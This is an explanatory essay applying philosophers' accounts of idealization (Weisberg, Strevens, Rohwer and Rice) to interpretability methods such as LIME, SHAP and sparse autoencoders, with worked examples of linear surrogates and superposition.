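# Weisberg's three kinds of idealization and the simplified models used to explain neural networks

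## Weisberg's three kinds of idealization

In the philosophy of science, idealization means deliberately introducing distortions into a model. Physicists treat the Earth as a point when they calculate its orbit around the Sun, and biologists write equations for infinitely large populations, though they know these assumptions are false. Philosophers call the thing a model represents its target, and the puzzle is why people can learn about a target from a model that is deliberately inaccurate.

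Accounts of idealization in the literature disagree. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher of science Michael Weisberg argued that the disagreement comes from lumping different practices together. He distinguished Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization and gave each its own justification. The distinction is useful because a scientist's reason for distorting a model limits what anyone may conclude from it. This matters in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, because researchers there often work with simplified models of the networks.

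A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts. For each input it computes further numbers, called activations. It is an unusual target for modelling because its developers can read all of these numbers. By contrast, the ecologist Richard Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a complete model of interacting species would have too many parameters to measure, some of which would take a lifetime each, and equations that even good computers could not solve. He added that even a solution would be an expression with no meaning for us. Someone with a trained network can do the measuring and calculating, but still faces the problem of meaning. The network's complexity makes it opaque to its developers, and more data would not change that.

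### Galilean idealization

A chemist who wants to predict how a molecule behaves would like its exact wavefunction, the mathematical object from which quantum mechanics derives the molecule's measurable properties. Nobody can write that function down exactly for a molecule with several electrons, so computational chemists approximate it. They often start by treating each electron as moving in the average field of all the others, although real electrons avoid one another individually. As computers improved, chemists included more of this avoidance in their calculations.

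This is one of Weisberg's examples of Galilean idealization, the introduction of distortions "with the goal of simplifying theories in order to make them computationally tractable". *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) quotes this definition and goes on to challenge the taxonomy. The justification for Galilean idealization is pragmatic and holds only until chemists have the computing power to do the better calculation.

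Galilean idealization is named after Galileo, who wanted to know how bodies fall in a medium without resistance. He had no such medium, so he studied fall where resistance was smallest and assumed that the ideal case would be much the same. The philosopher Ernan McMullin described the method in a 1985 paper, "Galilean Idealization". One of his examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which falsely assumes that the nucleus stays perfectly still and that the electron obeys Newtonian mechanics. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity to the electron's motion, and the corrected theory predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum. It also gives Bohr's results when the electron moves slowly compared with light. Removing a distortion in this way, to bring a model closer to its target, is called de-idealization.

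On Weisberg's account, the ultimate goal of de-idealization is a complete representation. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, consider this stricter than anything McMullin asked for, since he spoke of adding complexities back gradually. Philosophers still dispute whether de-idealization is possible or needed.

### Minimalist idealization

Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas at constant temperature, so that halving the volume doubles the pressure. One explanation of the law assumes that gas molecules never collide with each other, although in a real gas they do. At low pressure, adding the collisions would not change the model's predictions, so a physicist can leave the collisions out with no plan to restore them.

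A minimalist model, in Weisberg's sense, contains "only the core causal factors which gave rise to the phenomenon". These factors are the difference-makers, and Michael Strevens gives a test for them in his 2009 book *Depth*. He starts with an accurate causal model from which the phenomenon follows, then removes a factor. If the phenomenon still follows, the factor made no difference and can stay out. Otherwise it is a difference-maker and must be kept. He repeats this until no remaining factor can be removed.

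Strevens also argued that the false assumptions in an idealized model are useful because they indicate which factors do not matter. A physicist who assumes that molecules never collide is marking collisions as irrelevant to Boyle's law. On his view, the rest of the model is true and gives the difference-makers.

The Ising model, another of Weisberg's examples, goes much further in leaving things out. It represents a magnet as points on a line or a grid, each in one of two states, which physicists write as +1 or −1. In the simplest version the energy is

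E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and J is a positive number, so that neighbours in the same state lower the energy. There are no electrons in it and no crystal defects. On a two-dimensional grid the model still has a sharp transition: below a critical temperature most of the points line up, as they do in a magnetized piece of iron.

These distortions are justified because they help explain the phenomenon, and they remain justified even when more accurate models become possible. A faster computer would let a physicist track every collision in the gas, but this would not improve the explanation of Boyle's law. Scientific practice supports this. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Angela Potochnik points out that scientists still explain with the ideal gas law where more realistic treatments are possible, and that evolutionary ecologists still build game-theory models although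 other models represent genetic inheritance more accurately.

Weisberg also places in this category the philosopher Robert Batterman, who has written on why physically different systems behave alike. Rohwer and Rice object that Batterman explicitly denies that idealizations isolate causes. In his view, they show why the details that differ between systems are irrelevant to the behaviour the systems share. The objection has some force for the Ising model, since it is not obvious that a grid of two-valued points isolates the causes in any particular piece of iron.

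### Multiple-models idealization

The US National Weather Service forecasts with three models that contradict one another. Each rests on its own false assumptions, and forecasters have found that they predict best by using all three. Weisberg calls this multiple-models idealization, in which scientists build several related but incompatible models of a phenomenon, "not expecting a single best model to be generated".

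His justification draws on Levins, who wanted models that were general, realistic and precise but thought no model could maximize all three at once, so biologists gave one up. Fishery scientists gave up generality. They measured the few parameters that mattered for their own fish over the short term and made testable numerical predictions. Physicists who moved into ecology gave up realism and wrote exact predator-prey equations without time lags or any effect of crowding. Levins preferred to give up precision. He used flexible models, often just graphs, that assumed only that a curve rises or falls, and he made qualitative predictions, such as that one environment favours broader niches than another.

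Critics took Levins to mean that generality, realism and precision can never improve together. Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that this reading was absurd, since anyone could make a model worse in all three respects and then reverse the changes. He pictured the models available at a given time as points in a region, with generality along one axis and realism along the other. A poor model sits near the origin and can improve on both. A model on the outer boundary, where good modellers end up, can gain on one only by losing on the other.

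How long such idealizations last depends on where the trade-off comes from. Levins blamed partly the human mind, which can follow only a few variables at a time, and partly the aims themselves, which conflict. Better tools may ease a limit of calculation, so the Weather Service might one day retire two of its three models. Better tools will not help a biologist who wants one model to cover every predator and its prey and another to predict next year's cod. (Levins also hoped that a result on which differently simplified models agree would owe little to any one simplification.)

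### One model, two justifications

The three categories sort practices, and a single equation can belong to more than one. Chemists often treat a covalent bond, the shared pair of electrons that holds two atoms together, as a spring. If r is the distance between the atoms and r₀ the distance at which they rest, the energy of the spring is

V(r) = ½k(r − r₀)²,

with k for its stiffness. A real bond breaks if the atoms move far enough apart. This one never does.

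A chemist who models a bond as a spring because the true energy curve would take too long to compute, and who intends to replace the spring when time allows, is using Galilean idealization. Another chemist might use the same formula to explain why the bond vibrates at a characteristic frequency, and why the frequency drops when a heavier isotope replaces one of the atoms. This is minimalist idealization, because stiffness and mass explain both facts and the chemist does not want to add anything. Weisberg uses the case to show that the justification for an idealization determines which kind it is.

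The two chemists also need to answer a sceptic differently. The first admits that the model is wrong and needs to estimate how wrong. The second makes a bolder claim, that whatever the spring leaves out makes no difference to the frequency, and needs to test it. Nobody can tell from the formula alone whether its user needs to provide an estimate or a test.

Which factors count as difference-makers also depends on the question. About 1.05 boys are born for every girl. A classic evolutionary argument is enough to explain why the ratio is roughly 50:50. When one sex is rare, its members have more offspring on average, so parents who produce more of the rare sex have more grandchildren, and the ratio moves back towards equality. Explaining why the ratio is 1.05 to 1 requires further difference-makers, such as a difference between the sexes in early mortality, which a modeller could rightly leave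 out when explaining the rough ratio.

The same is true of the model that treats a chemical bond as a spring. Hydrogen chloride absorbs infrared light at about 2,886 waves per centimetre. If its bond were a perfect spring, its first overtone would be at exactly twice that, 5,772, but the measured value is about 5,668. A chemist explaining why the molecule has an overtone near double the frequency can ignore the difference of 104. To explain the difference itself, the chemist needs to describe how the bond departs from a perfect spring. A modeller therefore has to state how closely a minimalist model is meant to match the measurements in order to specify what it explains.

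### Five representational ideals

Each kind of idealization has a goal that guides the modeller, which Weisberg calls a representational ideal. He describes five of these ideals, each with rules about what to include in the model and how closely the model must match its target.

| Ideal | What to include | How close a match | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPLETENESS | Every property of the target, and whatever gives rise to it | As precise and accurate as possible throughout | Galilean |
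| SIMPLICITY | As little as possible | A rough match in overall behaviour | Multiple-models; also teaching and trying out ideas |
| 1-CAUSAL | Only the core causal factors | Accurate about those factors | Minimalist |
| MAXOUT | Anything that improves the output | As precise and accurate as possible, in the output only | Multiple-models, as in forecasting |
| P-GENERAL | Whatever lets the model cover more possible targets | The modeller's purpose decides | Multiple-models |

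Weisberg acknowledges that COMPLETENESS is out of reach for almost any target. Scientists can still use it to rank models that fall short. The model nearer to completeness is better, so a chemist improving a wavefunction knows which changes count as progress. The P in P-GENERAL stands for "possible". A biologist who follows this ideal counts the populations that could exist as well as the ones that do, on the view that a pattern common to many possible cases reveals more than a list of actual ones. Multiple-models idealization has no ideal of its own, and its practitioners may follow different ideals in different models of the same target.

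MAXOUT needs the most care because it guarantees nothing about a model's internal structure. A modeller who follows it chooses whichever model gives the most precise and accurate output, however the model produces it, and very different mechanisms can give identical outputs. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. Their answers agree for every n, so someone who sees only the answers has no reason to prefer either program and can't learn from one how the other works. In practice, modellers can compare outputs on only a finite set of cases, and models that agree on those may differ on others. This is a problem when someone treats accurate output as evidence about the mechanism, but not in weather forecasting, where people want the output itself. Learning about the mechanism requires other evidence, such as how the output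 changes when someone alters a part.

The list may leave out some of what modellers weigh. Rice (2025) says in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* that philosophers who took up Levins's trade-offs have focused almost entirely on representational ideals and missed many practical compromises.

### How much realism survives

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. Galilean idealization poses little problem for realists, because the modeller aims at the truth and expects to get closer to it. McMullin even used it to argue for realism. When Sommerfeld corrected a known falsehood in Bohr's model, McMullin argued, the predictions improved, as one would expect if the model was already roughly right about the atom.

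A realist has to claim less about minimalist models, because they are accurate about the difference-makers and permanently inaccurate elsewhere. The realist can accept this by giving up the idea that science always aims at the whole truth about its targets. Multiple-models idealization is harder for a realist to accept, since incompatible models cannot all be true and their makers don't expect a later model to resolve the conflict. The realist can answer that each model gets some part of the target right, but then somebody has to identify that part. Forecasters who keep three models because the forecasts are better have not tried to identify which part each model gets right.

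Potochnik thinks even the minimalist compromise doesn't go far enough. Game theorists explain cooperation between species by assuming that strategies spread in proportion to their success, which ignores how heredity works. Including the genetics makes the account more accurate, but it then covers fewer cases and obscures the general pattern. She argues that the false assumption helps people understand because it is false. She still wants the model as a whole to be accurate. The ideal gas law, for example, approximates the behaviour of many gases, though no gas consists of points that exert no forces on each other. Strevens would reply that the falsehood only marks what is irrelevant and that the true part of the model explains the phenomenon. They disagree about what understanding consists of, but on either view, anyone who relies on a model needs to know which of its parts its maker meant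 as true.

### The Hawk-Dove game and a fourth kind

Rohwer and Rice accept Weisberg's three kinds of idealization but use a case from evolutionary biology to argue that they don't cover everything. Animals of one species that compete for food or mates often hold back from serious violence. This puzzled biologists in the 1970s, because a winner who fought without restraint should leave more offspring. Many explained the restraint by saying that it benefited the species. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price set out to show that selection acting on individuals alone could produce it.

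In the simplest version of their game, a Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and a Dove makes a display and retreats if the other animal attacks. The resource is worth V in reproductive success and an injury costs C, with C larger than V. Two Hawks get (V − C)/2 each on average. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves share, at V/2 each. In a population of Doves a single Hawk prospers, and in a population of Hawks a single Dove does, because nothing is better than a likely injury. If p is the proportion of Hawks, the mixture is stable when both strategies earn the same:

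p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2,

which gives p = V/C. If an injury costs five times what the resource is worth, one animal in five is a Hawk and most encounters involve no fighting.

The game assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, pairs off at random and never varies in strength. Rohwer and Rice argue that these distortions fit none of Weisberg's three kinds. They are not multiple-models idealization, because one model is enough and no set of incompatible models is needed. Nor are they Galilean idealization. They do make the mathematics easier, but a faster computer would be no reason to remove them, because the modeller wants a result that covers very different species and added detail would tie it to one. Minimalist idealization seems to fit best, and Rohwer and Rice's argument is most contestable here. A minimalist model has to be accurate about the causes at work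 in some real system. A defender could argue that the game does capture one cause, natural selection, described very abstractly. Rohwer and Rice reply that no real population undergoes the type of selection in the game, at any level of description.

They call the missing category hypothetical pattern idealization. Researchers who use it study an invented situation to find out whether a general pattern could arise in a certain way, without claiming that it arose that way anywhere. Such a model can be explanatory without being an explanation, because it supports true beliefs that bear on a why-question. In this case, the belief is that restraint does not require selection for the good of the group. They see the same practice in economics. Thomas Schelling moved coins around a chessboard and showed that mild preferences for similar neighbours are enough to produce segregation, which many people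 had attributed to openly racist preferences.

The objection requires less change to the taxonomy than it first seems to. Rohwer and Rice note that Weisberg never called his list exhaustive. The ideal P-GENERAL already describes a modeller who cares about possible targets, so it fits the Hawk-Dove game even if none of the three kinds does. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg's *Idealization* (2014), a literature review published the following year, still lists three kinds.

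Whichever count is right, the Hawk-Dove game shows that a useful model may have no particular target. But a simplified model meant to explain one trained network has that network as its target, and anyone with the weights can check the model against it.

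## Linear surrogate models of a classifier's decisions

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each case it receives. For a loan application, the inputs might include the applicant's income and existing debt, and the label might be "approve" or "reject". When the classifier is a large neural network, nobody can follow the whole calculation from the inputs to a rejection, but the applicant and the bank may still want to know which inputs mattered. Many researchers therefore fit a much simpler model to the network's outputs and use it to explain the decision. The simpler model is called a surrogate model, and its target is the network.

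Linear surrogates are a good test for Weisberg's taxonomy because they are obviously false. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, but in a deep network the effect of one input usually depends on the values of the others.

### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an influential method of this kind. It explains one decision at a time and needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights.

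Suppose a classifier has labelled a message as being about atheism. LIME describes the message by inputs that a person can read, here the presence or absence of each word. (For a photograph it uses patches of similar pixels.) It makes many altered copies of the message, each with a random selection of words deleted, and runs the classifier on every copy. Then it fits a linear model to the results by making this sum as small as possible:

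Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z and g(z) is the surrogate's. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, so nearby copies count for more. The parameter σ sets how quickly it shrinks. LIME also limits how many inputs can have nonzero coefficients, so that a person can understand the result. For one photograph, Ribeiro and colleagues set the limit at ten patches.

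The method can expose a classifier's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier (not a neural network) that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the words that influenced its decision were "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism class, so the classifier had picked up a quirk of the data.

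They also described situations that LIME can't handle. Switching patches of an image on and off won't explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs as retro. And if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input being explained, it may be that no linear surrogate matches its outputs there faithfully, although the user can measure the mismatch on the altered copies.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee proposed a related method called SHAP. It starts with the difference between the classifier's output for a case and its average output, and divides that difference among the inputs. Each input's share is its average contribution over all possible orders of revealing the inputs.

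### The rationalization objection

Critics say that surrogates offer a plausible story made up afterwards in place of the network's actual reasons. Babic and colleagues, writing about health care in 2021, called the apparent advantage of such explanations "fool's gold". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, names this the rationalization objection and gives it three premises:

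1. The surrogate computes a different function from the network.
2. The surrogate's outputs do not always match the network's.
3. A surrogate with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults. A surrogate that matched the network everywhere would make the network unnecessary, since it would be just as accurate. But he argues that surrogates can still provide understanding, because good scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law rests on false assumptions and its predictions are very inaccurate outside certain conditions, yet students who learn it understand gases better.

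He argues that LIME's distortions have three benefits that distortions also have in science. They simplify, since a person could work through a linear equation with pen and paper. They mark what is irrelevant by giving it a blatantly false value, as when LIME greys out everything in a photograph except the cat's face. They also focus attention on the few of a network's huge number of regularities that a person cares about. A rejected applicant, for example, mainly wants to know which modest changes would have led to a different decision.

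Fleisher admits that mistakes can make a model simple too, so these benefits count as evidence only when the surrogate also succeeds in other ways, such as predicting well. He concedes that successful uses may be rare at present. He concludes only that nothing rules them out in principle, and the comparison with gases is enough to support this, though it doesn't establish whether any particular surrogate succeeds.

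### Is LIME a minimalist idealization?

Fleisher mentions Weisberg's distinction between Galilean and minimalist idealization in a footnote but sets it aside, saying that it doesn't affect his argument. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, nevertheless reads him as defending LIME as a minimalist idealization. If she is right, LIME must meet a demanding standard, because a minimalist model may distort only what makes no difference.

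Fleisher's account of flagging supports her reading, since he takes the idea partly from Strevens, but his account of focus does not. He illustrates focus with a game-theory model of vampire bats, which feed blood to other bats that failed to find any. Like the Hawk-Dove game, the model assumes an infinite, asexual population. Modellers leave out the real details, he writes, "precisely because they are difference-makers", as including them would obscure the pattern of interest. He holds that LIME also leaves out difference-makers that do not concern the person asking. Under Strevens's test, an idealization may not leave out difference-makers, even if no one cares about them.

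Narrowing the question could save the minimalist reading. In Fleisher's loan example, an enormous change to the applicant's existing loans might alter the decision, but a small one would not. If the question is only which small changes would alter the decision, existing loans make no difference to the answer and the surrogate may omit them, much as a biologist may omit early mortality when explaining why the sex ratio is roughly equal. This works as long as the applicant knows the question is that narrow.

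Narrowing does not help with LIME's cap on the number of inputs. If the cap is ten, the eleventh most influential input gets a coefficient of zero, just like an input with no influence. LIME may therefore leave out an input that makes a difference, whereas the explanation of Boyle's law leaves out collisions because they make no difference.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, had already compared surrogates with scientific models and reached the opposite conclusion to Fleisher's. Engineers can rely on Newtonian physics because they know where it is inaccurate, but loan applicants don't know this about a surrogate. Mittelstadt and colleagues complained that researchers generally avoided the testing that would reveal it, and preferred counterfactual explanations, which show the applicant an altered application that the network would have approved. A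 program can find one by querying the network directly, without a surrogate.

They also objected to linearity. A creature with six legs and four wings is probably a bee, and one with six legs and two wings may be a fly, but a creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. A linear model has one coefficient for legs and one for wings, and cannot express how the two combine.

Fleisher replies in a footnote that work on idealization and understanding shows that these worries are misplaced. That work rebuts the claim that a false model can never explain, but it doesn't address the complaint about unknown limits. His own example, the ideal gas law, strengthens that complaint, because physicists know very well when the law stops working.

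### Sullivan's three rules

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that being false doesn't by itself make an idealization bad, but she wants to evaluate idealizations one by one. One of her examples is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. Like the gas law's assumptions, this one was false, but it shifted blame from roads to farms, and the modellers had to remove it.

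Her framework is called SIDEs, short for "Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'". A researcher first states what the explanation is for, then identifies the kind of idealization involved and its justification. The researcher next gives rules that experiments can check, and finally makes sure the people who receive the explanation know its limits. The idealization fails if it falls short at any stage, or if the stages do not fit together.

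Sullivan also distinguishes the model-model question of how a surrogate idealizes the network from the model-world question of how the network idealizes something outside it, such as a disease. LIME and SHAP mainly concern the model-model question. Advice to a rejected applicant on how to get a loan next time also involves the model-world question, because an applicant who changes one thing may change others too, and the network may ignore those connections.

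For the model-model question, Sullivan adopts the working hypothesis that LIME and SHAP are minimalist idealizations, and she offers three possible rules for checking them. In her notation, b is the network (the "black box") and e is the surrogate.

| Rule | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| map | ∀x b(x) = e(x) | The surrogate and the network give the same output for every case x |
| elimination | ∀Y ⊂ Iₑ b(X − Y) = b(X) | X is the full set of inputs and Iₑ the set that the surrogate marks as irrelevant. Removing any group Y of those leaves the network's output unchanged |
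| prob | ∀x P(rule(x)) > t | Some other rule, such as map, holds with a probability above a threshold t |

Like MAXOUT, the map rule can't show which inputs the network relied on, even when the match is perfect. Elimination is closer to Strevens's own procedure, and researchers can apply it to one decision at a time. The prob rule might be good enough for a developer looking for bugs, but it may not be for a rejected applicant, who wants the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

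Elimination is harder to apply than it looks from its formula, because someone has to decide what removing an input means. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a loan classifier can only evaluate people who have a salary, so "removing" a salary means substituting another one, and it is unclear which. In photographs, replacing patches with grey makes patches that were already grey look unimportant, while blurring patches makes the classifier seem to ignore colour.

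### The evidence on LIME and SHAP

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP are at considerable risk of failing as minimalist idealizations. Her evidence on how well such methods match the black box is from 2019, when Lakkaraju and colleagues found that the best method they tested reached nearly 85% agreement and that LIME often scored lower. Sullivan thinks even a probability of 0.8 may be too low for minimalism's causal standard.

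In *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification* (2020), LIME agreed with the neural network BioBERT between 83% and 85% of the time on three sets of texts. The experiments in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used explanations alone to predict positive decisions. LIME's false positive rate was 19.78% on one credit dataset, 15.71% on another and 3.33% on a set of loans, while every other method compared had a rate of zero.

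All of these figures measure faithfulness to outputs. Failing the map criterion is also a less serious problem for LIME than for a method meant to describe a whole network, because the criterion covers every case and a LIME surrogate only has to match the network near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues said from the start that local faithfulness does not imply global faithfulness.

There is much less evidence about elimination, and Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested it. The closest evidence she cites is a 2020 attack in which Slack and colleagues got both LIME and SHAP to produce explanations that hid the most important input. This is a concern for anyone who audits a company's classifier with these methods. But the attack needed a classifier built to deceive, so we can't use it to estimate how often the methods break the elimination rule on an ordinary network.

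### Two invented classifiers

Elimination is easy to check on a classifier small enough to write out in full, such as one with three yes/no inputs, a, b and c, where 1 means present, 0 means absent, and c has no effect. A linear model fitted to all eight combinations, weighted equally, gives c a coefficient of zero in both examples below, so the table omits c.

| a | b | OR classifier | Its surrogate | XOR classifier | Its surrogate |
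|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

The OR classifier outputs 1 if a or b is present, or both. The best linear fit is

g = 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b.

If values above 0.5 count as 1, this surrogate matches every output and satisfies map. It also satisfies elimination, because c is the only input with a coefficient of zero and removing c never changes the output. Sullivan suggests that a full minimalist idealization may need to satisfy both rules.

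The surrogate is still misleading. When a and b are both present, its coefficients imply that removing a would lower the output by 0.5, but the output stays at 1 because b is enough. A user can correctly conclude that c is irrelevant and predict the label for any combination of inputs, but cannot read the coefficients as the effects of removing one input from this case. Elimination misses this problem because it tests only the inputs marked as irrelevant and does not require the others to make a difference in this case.

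The XOR classifier outputs 1 if exactly one of a and b is present. Adding a raises the output when b is absent and lowers it when b is present. These effects cancel over all the combinations, as do those of b, so both coefficients are zero and the surrogate is a constant 0.5. The surrogate therefore marks two real difference-makers as irrelevant. Removing either of them when it is present always flips the output, so the surrogate fails elimination. Its zero for c is correct, but a user can't distinguish it from the two wrong zeros. The error of 0.5 on every combination is at least a clear warning, but the user can conclude little more than that no linear model fits well when every combination counts equally.

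LIME would not count every combination equally, and its preference for nearby copies changes both results. Take the case where a and b are both present, and suppose that each removed input cuts a copy's weight to a third. The XOR coefficients become −0.5, which correctly indicates that removing either input raises the output. The OR coefficients fall to 0.25. As the weighting becomes more local still, the OR coefficients approach zero, and a and b both start to look irrelevant even though removing the two together turns a 1 into a 0. At that point it is the OR surrogate that breaks the elimination rule. (SHAP copes with this XOR case. If all combinations are equally likely, it gives a and b −0.25 each and c nothing.)

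### Surrogates as toy models

LIME's surrogates are local, but Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, is more interested in surrogates that describe a whole classifier. These take a form non-experts can use, such as a short list of if-then rules. He compares them to toy models in science, which are very simple and highly idealized, like the Ising model. One of his examples is a small decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a much larger model that sorts patients by diabetes risk. The tree was less accurate than the original, but people could use it to pick out high-risk groups of patients.

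Páez argues that toy surrogates fit neither of the two Weisberg categories he considers. They are not Galilean idealizations, because nobody plans to de-idealize them. A fully de-idealized surrogate would be the model it was supposed to explain. This seems right about the surrogate as a whole, and it holds for LIME too, but not for some of the shortcuts used to compute an explanation. Exact SHAP values are hard to calculate, so Lundberg and Lee suggested assuming that the inputs are independent. Nobody seems to have classified that assumption in print, but it fits Weisberg's definition of Galilean idealization, since a better method of calculation would be a reason to drop it.

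Páez's argument that toy surrogates are not minimalist either (he calls minimalist idealization "Aristotelian") is weaker. Researchers can usually build many equally accurate surrogates that use different inputs. Páez reasons that a factor either makes a difference or doesn't, so a method that yields many answers can't be finding the difference-makers, and that there is no known ground truth to decide between them. But the OR classifier has two minimal answers. When a and b are both present, Strevens's procedure can discard either one and keep the other. The network itself also provides a ground truth for the model-model question. Anyone able to run it can remove an input and check the output, and that test may well distinguish between two equally accurate surrogates.

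Páez proposes treating surrogates as tools and judging them by what people can do with them. On this view, someone understands a classifier if they can predict what it would do with a different case and can use that knowledge, so researchers need to test surrogates on their intended users. They often don't run such tests. In a survey Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study. Applying his standard would reveal the fault in the OR surrogate that Sullivan's rules allow, because a user who trusted the coefficients would wrongly predict the effect of removing a.

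### From the network to the world

Scientists often use LIME and SHAP to try to learn about the phenomenon a network was trained on, such as the brain or the economy. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), Oh and Jin argue that a reliable network and a faithful explanation of it are not enough for this, however good both become. Scientists establish reliability by comparing the network's predictions with what happens in the world, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network. Neither comparison involves how the phenomenon works. Two networks could predict perfectly through different internal structures, and faithful explanations of them would then describe different mechanisms, at most one of which could be the phenomenon's own. Oh and Jin apply the argument to accounts of a network's internal circuits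 as well as to surrogates.

They allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, if independent theory or experiment supports it. One of their examples comes from DeGrave and colleagues, who in 2021 trained networks to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images but lost about half their performance at new hospitals, because the infected and healthy patients' images in the training data had come from different sources. Maps of the influential regions highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the image edges and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping a marker between an infected and a healthy patient's image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps were faithful. But they displayed the markers in the same way as the cloudy areas of lung, and telling which of the two was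 related to the disease required knowing where the images came from.

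## Sparse-autoencoder features and the error they leave

LIME and SHAP treat a network as a closed box, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what its weights and activations do. Each neuron in a network produces a single activation. In a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) of a text, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so describing neurons one by one explains little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations in terms that people may find easier to read.

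### How an SAE rewrites activations

For a given input, the activations at one point in a network form a list of numbers, the vector x. An SAE has a dictionary of n directions, v₁ to vₙ, usually many more than there are numbers in x. It splits the vector up as

x = b + f₁v₁ + … + fₙvₙ + e

Here b is a fixed vector, and each fᵢ is the strength of one direction, which is zero or positive. For any input, nearly all the strengths are zero. The error e is whatever the other terms leave out. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

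Training adjusts the dictionary to make this loss small, on average, over many activation vectors:

‖e‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖vᵢ‖

The first term penalizes error. The second penalizes the use of many features, or strong ones, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The second term causes some error even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose x consists of a single feature direction of length 1 at strength 3, and the dictionary contains exactly that direction. The SAE minimizes (3 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 3 − λ/2. If λ is 1, the SAE gives a strength of 2.5 and leaves an error of 0.5. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths, which avoids this error.

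Anyone who explains a network by its labelled features distorts it in four ways. They treat its activations as a weighted sum of fixed directions, assume that few directions matter at a time, drop the reconstruction error, and replace each feature's full pattern of activity with a few words. No published work appears to sort these distortions by Weisberg's kinds. The closest is Sullivan's, which covers explanations such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals. The classifications below therefore come directly from the definitions of Weisberg and of Rohwer and Rice.

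### The toy model of superposition

The idea that a network might hold more features than it has neurons to store them in is called superposition. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied it in a toy network, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe by the equation

s′ = ReLU(WᵀWs + b)

The list s gives the strengths of invented features. The matrix W compresses them into fewer numbers, Wᵀ expands them again, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The network must output the same strengths it was given.

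Five features can share two numbers if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When only the first feature is on, at strength 1, the expansion gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Setting b to −0.31 for every feature removes the false readings, and the first feature comes out at 0.69. But if the first and third features are on together, each pushes the other below zero, so both come out at 0, while the second feature, which is off, comes out at 0.31. The arrangement works only if features are rarely on together. Olah and colleagues saw pentagons of this kind when each feature was active a quarter of the time.

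This toy network is a good candidate for Rohwer and Rice's hypothetical pattern idealization. Its features are invented and independent of one another, and it represents no particular language model. It supports the belief that training can produce superposition, but not that it did so in a given network. An SAE, by contrast, is fitted to one network, so its user needs evidence from that network that the activations are sparse sums of directions.

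SAEs also started out simple and abstract, as Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, think scientific models often do. Such models have no earlier, more detailed version to go back to. Knuuttila and Morgan are replying to a picture common among philosophers, in which a scientist starts with the full complexity of the world, simplifies it, and could reverse the steps later.

### Is the error temporary?

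On a Galilean reading, SAEs leave an error because current dictionaries are too small or training methods too crude, and researchers should expect to remove it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that size alone will do it. As the number of features n grows, the error best fits a power law plus a constant:

error ≈ An^(−α) + C

The first term shrinks towards zero, but C does not. If the trend continues, even an enormous dictionary of the same design will leave an error of about C.

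The same paper also gives some support to the Galilean reading. In SAEs for one of Google's Gemma models, a linear transformation of the activations accounts for a large fraction of the error. The size of a large SAE's error on each token is also predictable from a small SAE's error, so the two tend to do badly on the same tokens. An error with this much structure is a clue about what to repair. Luo and Chua describe a case from astronomy in which Newton's theory at first predicted only about half of the observed drift in the Moon's orbit, which led people to doubt his theory of gravity. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation one order further, and the extra terms closed the gap. The SAE result leaves room for a similar success through a better design, though the constant term is evidence against achieving it through size alone.

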